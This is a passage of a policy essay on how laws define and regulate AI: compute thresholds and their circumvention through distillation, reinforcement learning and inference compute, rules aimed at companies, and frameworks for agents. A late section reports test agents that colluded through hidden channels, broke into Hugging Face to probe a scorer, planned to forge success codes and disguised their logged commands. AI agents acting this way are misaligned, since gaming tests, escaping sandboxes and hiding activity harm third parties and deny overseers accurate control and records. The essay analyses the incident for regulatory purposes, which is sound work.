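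Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as newer models do better on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it instead. They point out that leading developers have used their efficiency gains to build bigger models, so that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At a fourfold rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold has to rise to keep covering only the leading models.

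The two proposals serve different purposes. A regulator that wants early warning of abilities no model has had before should watch the largest training runs and raise the threshold as they grow. If it instead wants to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold and accept that the rules will cover more developers each year.

Erben and colleagues prefer early warning, and would rely on other laws and whatever defences society has built by then to handle the spread of older abilities. This plan is reasonable for software flaws, which companies can repair once they know about them, but less reassuring for pathogens, because vaccines and hospital capacity take much longer to provide than a software update.

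### Distillation and reinforcement learning

A developer can also stay under a threshold by building on others' existing models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. A developer can also use *distillation*, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher".

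Training a student model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that took another 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the law counts this compute, the student's total is only 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher doesn't count.

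Heim and Koessler's claim that thresholds are hard to circumvent holds for a developer that trains a model from scratch with fixed methods, but not for one that trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. The best defence of the claim is that the student depends on the teacher, whose developer does have duties. That developer can limit who copies the teacher's outputs, but not if it has published the parameters. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2023 and suggested light requirements on publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, since somebody else could train them further. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly by also covering models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million.

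*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well, raises a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler report that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model by the same amount as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵. In 2024 they expected these gains to have limits, and proposed lowering thresholds by a factor of about ten as a safety margin.

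Developers have since put more of their compute into this later phase. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that it took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. If V3's training was the other 80%, R1 took about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half the EU's threshold. Counting reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, is sensible, but it doesn't put R1 over that threshold.

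Erben and colleagues write that thresholds would become useless for prevention if developers generally shifted to improving existing models in ways that take little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this shift in the figures for total compute. But they also write that pre-training correlates less strongly with ability than it used to, and that they would not have predicted R1's methods a year earlier. A regulator should probably treat the group's confidence about the next few years with some caution.

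### Compute spent when the model runs

A model can also do better on a hard problem if it generates more reasoning before answering. A dense model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 times as many. The model's training compute is the same in both cases.

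*Beyond Training* compares the existing threshold rules and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this gap could undermine the whole approach, because a user who can pay for enough compute to run a model below the threshold could make it perform like one above it.

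The same paper notes, however, that extra computation eventually stops helping unless researchers find better ways to use it, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The model still has to be good enough to recognise a promising line of reasoning when it produces one.

If a law counted the compute used to run a model, the same model might be covered when a bank runs it overnight but not when a student asks it a quick question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one for systems that also use a lot of compute when they run. This seems workable for a company that sells access to its own model, since the company controls how long the model reasons, but it would do little about models that people download and run themselves. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping training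 compute as an early screen and writing separate rules for what happens after training.

### Narrow biological models

Some dangerous models are small because they do only one thing. Anderljung and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. The program found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more specific laws would suit those models better.

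Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". By July 2024, one model had probably crossed it. The word "primarily" left a gap. If 40% of a model's training data was biological sequences and the rest was ordinary text, the developer had to report the model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the biological threshold.

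Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good measure for specialised biological tools. These tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more to what such a tool can do, and researchers know much less about how its abilities grow with compute. Heim and Koessler are more open to a threshold for language models trained on biological sequences, but think the evidence there is also limited.

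Since President Trump revoked the order, none of the laws in the table has had a separate threshold for biology. A narrow model for designing proteins isn't general-purpose, so the EU's systemic-risk rules don't apply to it either. Newsom gave the risk from narrow models as a reason for his veto, and SB 53 did not address it.

### The growing number of covered models

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Such forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to more than 2,000 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

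The price of computation is also falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026, so the threshold gradually comes to cover the smaller companies it was meant to exempt.

The EU has few people to deal with this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. If the forecast for 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, it will have more than four models for each member of staff. The workload may be lighter than that, because many of the models will be old or will be versions of one another, and a regulator need not test each version from the beginning. But any time staff spend on a harmless model from 2024 leaves them less time for new ones.

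The AI Act's wording suggests that the threshold should change over time. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B is still above the threshold at the end of 2026, though it is no longer one of the most advanced models. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it has to make that case to the Commission.

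### Proposals to raise or replace the EU's number

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewed twice a year, so that the rules cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as well as a way to rebut the presumption.

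The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it has not done so. When it proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained in Euronews (2025) that the amendments did not raise the "outdated" threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still made no commitment in April 2026, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), from October, still gives the EU's figure as 10²⁵.

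Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would be an improvement if the Commission also used its power to classify efficient models individually. Otherwise, the threshold would no longer cover Llama 3.1 and still wouldn't cover DeepSeek-V3.

Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. This would keep the number of covered models fairly stable, but a company's duties could change because a competitor trained a larger model. The largest developers would also have some influence over the threshold, because they could choose what to disclose. The threshold would still not cover a small, efficient model like V3.

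CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, raises the more basic objection that thresholds based on a single number depart significantly from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. A threshold based on training operations depends on a particular way of building AI, and lawmakers would need to replace it if developers moved to a very different one.

Some proposals would use compute to set outright limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. Their bans on training start at levels between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the strictest would also limit later training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends a compute threshold at which development would pause,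 arguing that tests of a finished model can't cover every risk it might pose. That may be true, but it means using a crude measure for much more than filtering. A ban could stop useful work if the threshold is too low, or permit the training run that the treaty was supposed to prevent if it is too high.

The main alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have *capability thresholds* in their safety policies, which call for stronger security and controls when a model can do certain dangerous things. It proposes using the same tests to decide who may have access to which abilities. Capability thresholds would treat DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 according to their abilities. But a developer can run the tests only once it has a model, so a government would still need another way to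 find out which companies were training one.

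## Regulating companies or uses instead of the technology

Lawmakers have to keep updating compute or capability thresholds because the technology keeps changing. Some legal scholars would rather base the law on something more stable, but they disagree about what. Some would regulate harmful conduct, whatever tool a person uses. Others would list particular risks and uses, and the most recent proposals would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models.

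### Laws that caught the wrong target

The argument for not defining AI at all draws on older laws whose definitions failed. Casey and Lemley (2020) argue in *You Might Be a Robot* that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, and that even a thoughtful one can soon cover too much or too little. In the 1980s, for example, Congress wrote a computer crime law to protect "federal interest computers" without foreseeing how many things would contain a computer. The term technically fits "a surprisingly large number of refrigerators", according to Casey and Lemley (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019).

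Lawmakers wrote other laws assuming that only people could drive. Some American states required every car to have a driver, so companies had to put a person in the driver's seat of each self-driving car they tested.

Casey and Lemley's example of California's law on social media bots is weaker. They warn that the law is so broad that carrying a smartphone might make a person a bot. But according to *I Smell a Bot*, which considers the definition fairly narrow, the law defines a bot as an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". An account whose owner writes the posts on a phone doesn't meet that definition. An account on which an app posts its owner's running times every morning might, even though it has nothing to do with foreign influence campaigns.

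Lawmakers still write definitions with this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *nobody knows what a robot is* describes the proposed GUARD Act of 2026, which would have intelligence agencies assess whether certain walking robots belong on a federal list of risky equipment. The bill covers robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", so it would not cover a six-legged robot that could send the same video to the same foreign server as a four-legged one.

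### Verbs instead of nouns

Casey and Lemley advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Congress did this in 2016 with a law against ticket scalping. The law restricts getting around the captchas and other barriers that ticket websites use to keep bots out. Because it does not try to define a scalper's bot, it will also cover software that nobody has written yet.

Some laws do have to distinguish robots from people or ordinary machines. For these, Casey and Lemley propose "Turing's Razor", named after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who suggested judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. Courts would identify robots case by case, using six functional criteria. For example, a person might steer a drone that balances itself in the wind. A court could treat the drone as a robot in a dispute about the balancing software and as an ordinary aircraft in a dispute about where the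 pilot flew it. A statute would have to choose one answer in advance. If a law does need a definition, Casey and Lemley want a regulator to write it and treat it as temporary.

Nicholas Garcia makes a related argument in "When Not to Define AI", the closing chapter of the 2026 handbook by Cavello and colleagues, published by Aspen Digital. AI can make discrimination, deception and unsafe products more common or harder to detect, but all three predate it. Garcia thinks a law aimed directly at such harms will often last longer. He points to early American telecommunications law, whose drafters had voice calls over dedicated circuits in mind. Regulators later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets, such as the internet.

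Garcia also notes that AI laws often depend less on their definition of AI than on other terms, such as "developer" or "consequential decision", which determine who has duties and when. He suggests that those terms would sometimes be enough on their own. He asks drafters to consider first whether the law's aims depend on a system being AI, though he doesn't reject definitions altogether.

This advice works best for conduct that the law already regulates. A legislature can ban reckless driving without defining AI because traffic law has dealt with driving for a century. A duty to test a language model before release, or to protect its parameters from thieves, has no such history, so the law has to specify who has the duty and which models it covers. If courts decide this case by case, they usually rule after somebody has been hurt, but a company needs to know before it starts training whether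 it must hire a tester. Schuett adds that leaving the definition to judges changes "only the actor who has to solve" the problem, although he accepts that lawyers trained in different legal traditions disagree about this.

### Schuett's alternative

Schuett agrees that lawmakers should not base a law's scope on the term "AI", but he thinks they can define the causes of particular risks. He says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Most of these six requirements come from principles that already bind legislatures. For example, EU laws must not go further than their objectives require, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means.

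He then divides the causes of risk into how developers build a system, what people use it for and what it can do. The table shows whether he thinks each kind of definition meets his requirements.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technique, such as reinforcement learning | Use, such as facial recognition | Capability, such as moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cover too much | No | No | Yes | No |
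| Doesn't cover too little | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practical to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Only a definition based on use avoids covering too much. A definition based on the ability to move objects, for example, would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. For more precision, Schuett would combine several elements, as in a law for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

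The combination excludes more harmless systems, but it is also more likely to miss dangerous ones, and every option in his table already fails the requirement not to miss them. If the police bought a facial recognition system trained without human labels, his example would not cover it. A legislature could add a clause for that system, but it would have to anticipate each dangerous combination.

Schuett thought the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already came close to his approach. He called the term "AI" in the proposal an "empty shell" because the annexed lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered. The final act kept the list of uses.

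The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) also considers it broadly feasible to regulate domestic applications of AI, and points out that governments are already doing so. He thinks it is much harder to regulate the development of the most advanced models, partly because governments would struggle to verify compliance.

Rules about uses can still be very broad. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, an automated-decision bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job or service. A small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the impact of the site's algorithm, because the algorithm would decide who saw the advert. The firm might also have had to do an assessment if it used a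 chatbot to draft the job description.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that regulating how people use a model can't address some dangers. If training has produced a model that deceives or blackmails its users, requiring them to take care will do very little.

### Britain's sector regulators

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed regulating uses of AI. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, because each creates a legal difficulty. A system that learns from data may produce results nobody can explain, and a system that acts without a person's control makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

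This description created no legal duties, so a mistake in it matters less than one in a binding definition. The government left existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. Each regulator could interpret "AI" in more detail for its own sector. The medicines regulator, for example, already knows how to assess a diagnostic device and does not need a general AI authority to explain the risks.

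The best objection is that some activities have no regulator of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in 2023 that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment. The data protection and equality authorities can each deal with some of the problems a biased hiring tool causes, but neither supervises recruiters the way the financial regulator supervises banks.

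Regulating by sector can also miss problems with general-purpose models. If one model gives bad advice in a hospital, a bank and a school, three authorities may each see a minor problem in their own sector, and none is responsible for examining the model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) therefore recommends rules for the developers of frontier models alongside rules for uses. It prefers broad principles to detailed instructions, and warns that companies might leave the British market if the UK requires things they don't already do.

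The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. In early December 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI law, so existing regulators handled most AI regulation under the powers they already had.

### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the main object of regulation for frontier AI. They compare AI companies with banks. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators watch the whole institution. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because one that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe whatever its maker does next. A widely used AI system is more like the bank account, because its safety depends on how the company monitors it, updates it and responds to attacks.

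Companies also change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at maths and coding but probably used too little training compute to meet the usual American threshold. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini without needing an amendment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

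A spending threshold does not entirely avoid defining the technology. The sample clause counts spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical human's. Two accountants could disagree about whether a search engine team's salaries belong in that total, but this would rarely matter if the leading companies spend many times the threshold.

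Regulating the company also makes some duties easier to write. A law that requires a safety report for each "new model" has to specify how much retraining makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or selling. They would also require it to report major decisions between these regular reports.

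Another model comes from American finance. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that would set binding rules for every frontier developer under a federal agency's supervision. The executive branch was considering one in 2026.

### What a company rule can reach

A product rule applies once a company puts a product on the market. Many of the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan arise earlier or don't involve a product. A developer might carelessly store a secret method for training powerful models, and a foreign government might steal it. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety monitoring. Or it might use a powerful model only to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the developer's other software, staff and strategies.

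Several models can also be more dangerous together than any of them is alone. Suppose a company has a very capable agent and a much weaker model that contains secret information about pathogens that the agent lacks. Both could comply with a rule that applies to each model separately, but a rule for the company could cover the risks of using them together.

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers several kinds of internal conduct. The table compares it with a simple rule that applies only to products on sale. The duties apply only to "large frontier developers" unless the table says otherwise.

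| Conduct inside the company | Simple product rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security for an unreleased model's parameters | No duty | Company must publish and follow its security practices |
| Heavy internal use of an unreleased model | No duty | Company must assess catastrophic risks and send the state summaries, normally every three months |
| Dropping a safety procedure | No duty | Company must publish any material change to its safety framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
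| Punishing a safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger | No duty | Forbidden, for smaller frontier developers too |
| Careless handling of a secret training method | No duty | No specific duty |

Real product laws can cover more than this simple rule does. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to manage risks from development as well as use, but only if they place a model on the EU market. SB 53 applies once a company starts training a model above the law's compute threshold, even if it never sells the model.

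The California duties are still fairly light, because each company writes its own safety framework and the state can fine it for failing to follow it. A company that promises less therefore has less to comply with. The duty to report theft is also narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company may not have to tell the state about a stolen model until that happens.

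### The $500 million revenue test

SB 53 does not go as far as Ball and Ramakrishnan's main proposal. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar arrangement as a sensible intermediate step, with a model-based test to decide which companies are covered and duties that apply to the whole company.

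New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). From 1 January 2027, every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also register and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later.

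The revenue test is easy to apply because a company can check its accounts each January to see whether it has the heavier duties. But revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of how dangerous its work is, and it can also understate what the company can afford. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends most of it on training and has nothing to sell yet. It can easily afford a safety framework, but neither state requires it to write one. If it never releases its model, California doesn't require it to publish a report on the model either.

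Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover this start-up in the first year it planned to spend more than $1 billion. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also cover it, since that version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A spending test seems better for regulating internal conduct, because a company can do a lot of risky research before it has any customers.

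### Splitting a company to stay below the line

A company could try to avoid the revenue test by putting its research in one firm and its sales in another. SB 53 deals with the simplest version of this by counting the revenue of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. If a parent company owns a laboratory with no revenue and a sales firm with $2 billion in revenue, the laboratory counts as large.

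Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and regulators have long experience with such schemes. Judges can disregard a sham company and hold its owners responsible, and American labour law can treat closely connected firms as one employer. An attempt to split up a frontier developer would also be hard to hide because there are so few of them.

A revenue threshold is harder to apply to contracts between independent companies. A laboratory could license its model to a distributor for $400 million a year, and the distributor could collect $2 billion from customers. If neither company controls the other, they are not affiliates and the laboratory stays below the threshold. The arrangement might be a way to avoid the law or just ordinary business. A spending test would be harder to avoid this way, because the laboratory would still pay for the training.

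### Small companies with dangerous models

The most serious objection to regulating large developers is that dangerous abilities may spread to small ones. If a company with 20 employees could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule that covers only the richest companies would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and write that they "do not have any very good answer". They doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without international cooperation, and they worry about what such limits would do to personal liberty. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They would also keep the rules for the leading companies, whose models may be the first to show new dangers.

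California's legislature recognized the same problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". For now, smaller companies have duties only if they train a model above the compute threshold. Those companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the bill's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so this clause does not let the state fine smaller ones for failing to report.

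*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for developers of general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, regardless of spending or compute. This definition would cover a small company with an excellent model, but it would stop covering a model that fell 13 months behind, even though the model would still have all its dangerous abilities.

New York may soon impose stricter rules on large developers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports on a proposal for independent audits and possible limits on AI companies' computing resources. Audits would address the weakness of letting companies describe their own safety practices, but they would not apply to small companies unless the law also changed which developers it covers.

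## AI agents and companion chatbots

Some recent rules depend on what a product does when people use it, rather than on a company's revenue or a model's training compute. An *AI agent* takes actions for its user, such as sending emails, paying invoices or running code. A *companion chatbot* keeps up something like a friendship or romance with its user. Governments began writing separate texts about each in 2025 and 2026.

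### The case for looking at behaviour

The same language model can translate a menu, handle a company's purchasing or act as a user's girlfriend. Its training compute is the same in every case, so a compute threshold can't distinguish these uses. A companion chatbot can also run on a small model, far below any legal threshold. The provider's stated purpose isn't much more help, because a lonely teenager may turn to a homework assistant for companionship every night.

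A system's behaviour is also a guide to which duties make sense. A program that pays invoices needs a spending limit, and a chatbot that people confide in needs a plan for responding when a user mentions suicide. Neither precaution would be much use in a translation tool, even one built on the same model.

The drawback of defining a system by its behaviour is that the behaviour can change with a setting. A chatbot becomes an agent when a customer connects it to a mailbox, and its developer may never find out. Drafters therefore have to choose whether to define a system by what it does, what its makers designed it to do or what it could do.

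### Singapore, NIST and the European Commission

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls it the first of its kind. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes the agents that the framework covers as able to plan, reason and act independently to achieve a user's objectives. The OECD's definition of an AI system is broader and includes systems that only make recommendations, which a person may ignore.

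The framework is for every organisation that uses agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists four parts: assessing and limiting the risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached agents as a security problem. Its concept paper of early 2026 covers how a company can identify the agents in its computer systems and control what they can access. According to Biometric Update, the project would examine ways to trace each action to the agent that took it and to the person who gave the agent its permissions. NIST would mostly adapt existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets people give one app limited access to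 their account on another without sharing a password.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent pays €9,000 to the wrong supplier using the finance department's shared login. The records show only that somebody in finance made the payment. They would also show which agent paid and which manager had authorised it if the agent had its own identity. A €2,000 limit on the agent's permissions would have stopped the payment.

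NIST's work creates no legal duties, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that such frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers put in their contracts. The public could comment on the concept paper until 2 April 2026.

The European Commission thinks the AI Act's existing definitions cover agents. It describes an agent as something that takes input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. An agent usually has an interface, so the act's rules for AI systems can apply to it, along with the rules for the general-purpose model inside it. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate the model as having systemic risk.

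The AI Act already requires logs for high-risk systems, so logs are the least new of the three controls. Identity and permissions add more, because a purchasing agent can qualify as AI under the act's definition, but no rule for ordinary systems limits which accounts it may open or how much it may spend. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the act's advisory forum was still discussing agents as a possible subject for its work.

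### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did instead. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

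OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone. They held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. METR believes OpenAI never added that check.

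According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on parts of Hugging Face's production system, gained administrator access to one group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side.

The internal research model that played the largest part was a prototype OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

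METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did and why, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It is not evidence about whether OpenAI took enough care, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

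### Would identity, permissions and logs have helped?

The agents' earlier conduct supports NIST's emphasis on identity. In May, OpenAI's agents built a message board in the package store using a login that OpenAI had given all of them. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July. Within days, agents were communicating again by writing messages in folder names, which required only the permissions they needed to install software. Tight permissions are useful, but someone has to foresee what an agent can do with each one.

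The agents also interfered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent had made some of the commands it ran look like different ones. These were small trials, and Greenblatt reports that the investigators never saw an agent alter the original source of the transcripts. A rule on logs should still require a company to store them where its agents can't write to them.

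Records help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity from an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package store as a message board. The on-call team advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

### Which definition covered the agents?

The table applies earlier definitions to the July agents, on a plain reading of each text.

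| Definition | Did the agents meet it? | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Smart robot", European Parliament, 2017 | No, unless a server counts as a physical support | None; the resolution was not binding |
| Automated decision, GDPR | No; they made no decision about a person's rights or prospects | None |
| Autonomous weapon, US directive | No; it excludes cyber capabilities | None |
| AI system, EU AI Act | Yes | Doubtful, because of the exclusion for testing before release |
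| General-purpose model with systemic risk, EU AI Act | Probably for Sol; disputed for the prototype | Duties to manage risks and report serious incidents, where they apply |
| Frontier model, California's SB 53 | Yes, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Applies before release, but few incidents are reportable |
| Agent, Singapore's framework | Yes | None; it is voluntary and meant for organisations using agents in Singapore |

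The European Commission takes a broad view of its powers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Soares also writes that OpenAI failed to file a report the act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. If the Commission is right that the act required this report, an accident during testing can trigger the act's duties.

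Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. That is a serious problem for the Commission when the model is a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The Commission's position is stronger for Sol, but Sol played a small part. Another researcher, Harshvardhan Pandit, points out that a power to withdraw a model achieves little if the company says it has already switched to another. He suggests regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

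SB 53 fits the facts better because it also covers unreleased models. Companies must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so that exception may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the company, since Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

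Ordinary hacking law has a different gap. The main American statute punishes someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, because it isn't a person, and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. Casey and Lemley recommend laws that ban an act without defining the technology, but such a law works poorly here if it depends on what a human meant to do.

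A rule for agents could fill this gap by putting duties on whoever runs a system that can act on other people's computers, whether or not the system has been released. The hard part is defining "can". OpenAI thought it had sealed these agents off, so a rule based on the access a company intends to give would have missed them. A rule based on ability would cover every capable agent in every test environment. The broader rule seems better if the duties are modest, such as keeping secure logs, having someone ready to stop a run, and telling the victim promptly.

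### Are agents an old category?

The new descriptions of agents add very little to earlier definitions. In 2015, Calo described robots as systems that sense, process and act. The American definition of AI from 2018 mentioned software agents by name, and by then AI textbooks had for decades defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. The Commission's description might cover a spam filter that moves messages to another folder.

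The critics are right about the definition but not about the duties. The 2018 text did not require a company to give each software agent its own identity or to limit its permissions, and few agents at the time could do much with a stolen password. The Commission can reasonably say that "AI system" already covers agents, but it would still have to add the missing duties and choose a term for the systems they apply to.

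### The deaths behind the companion laws

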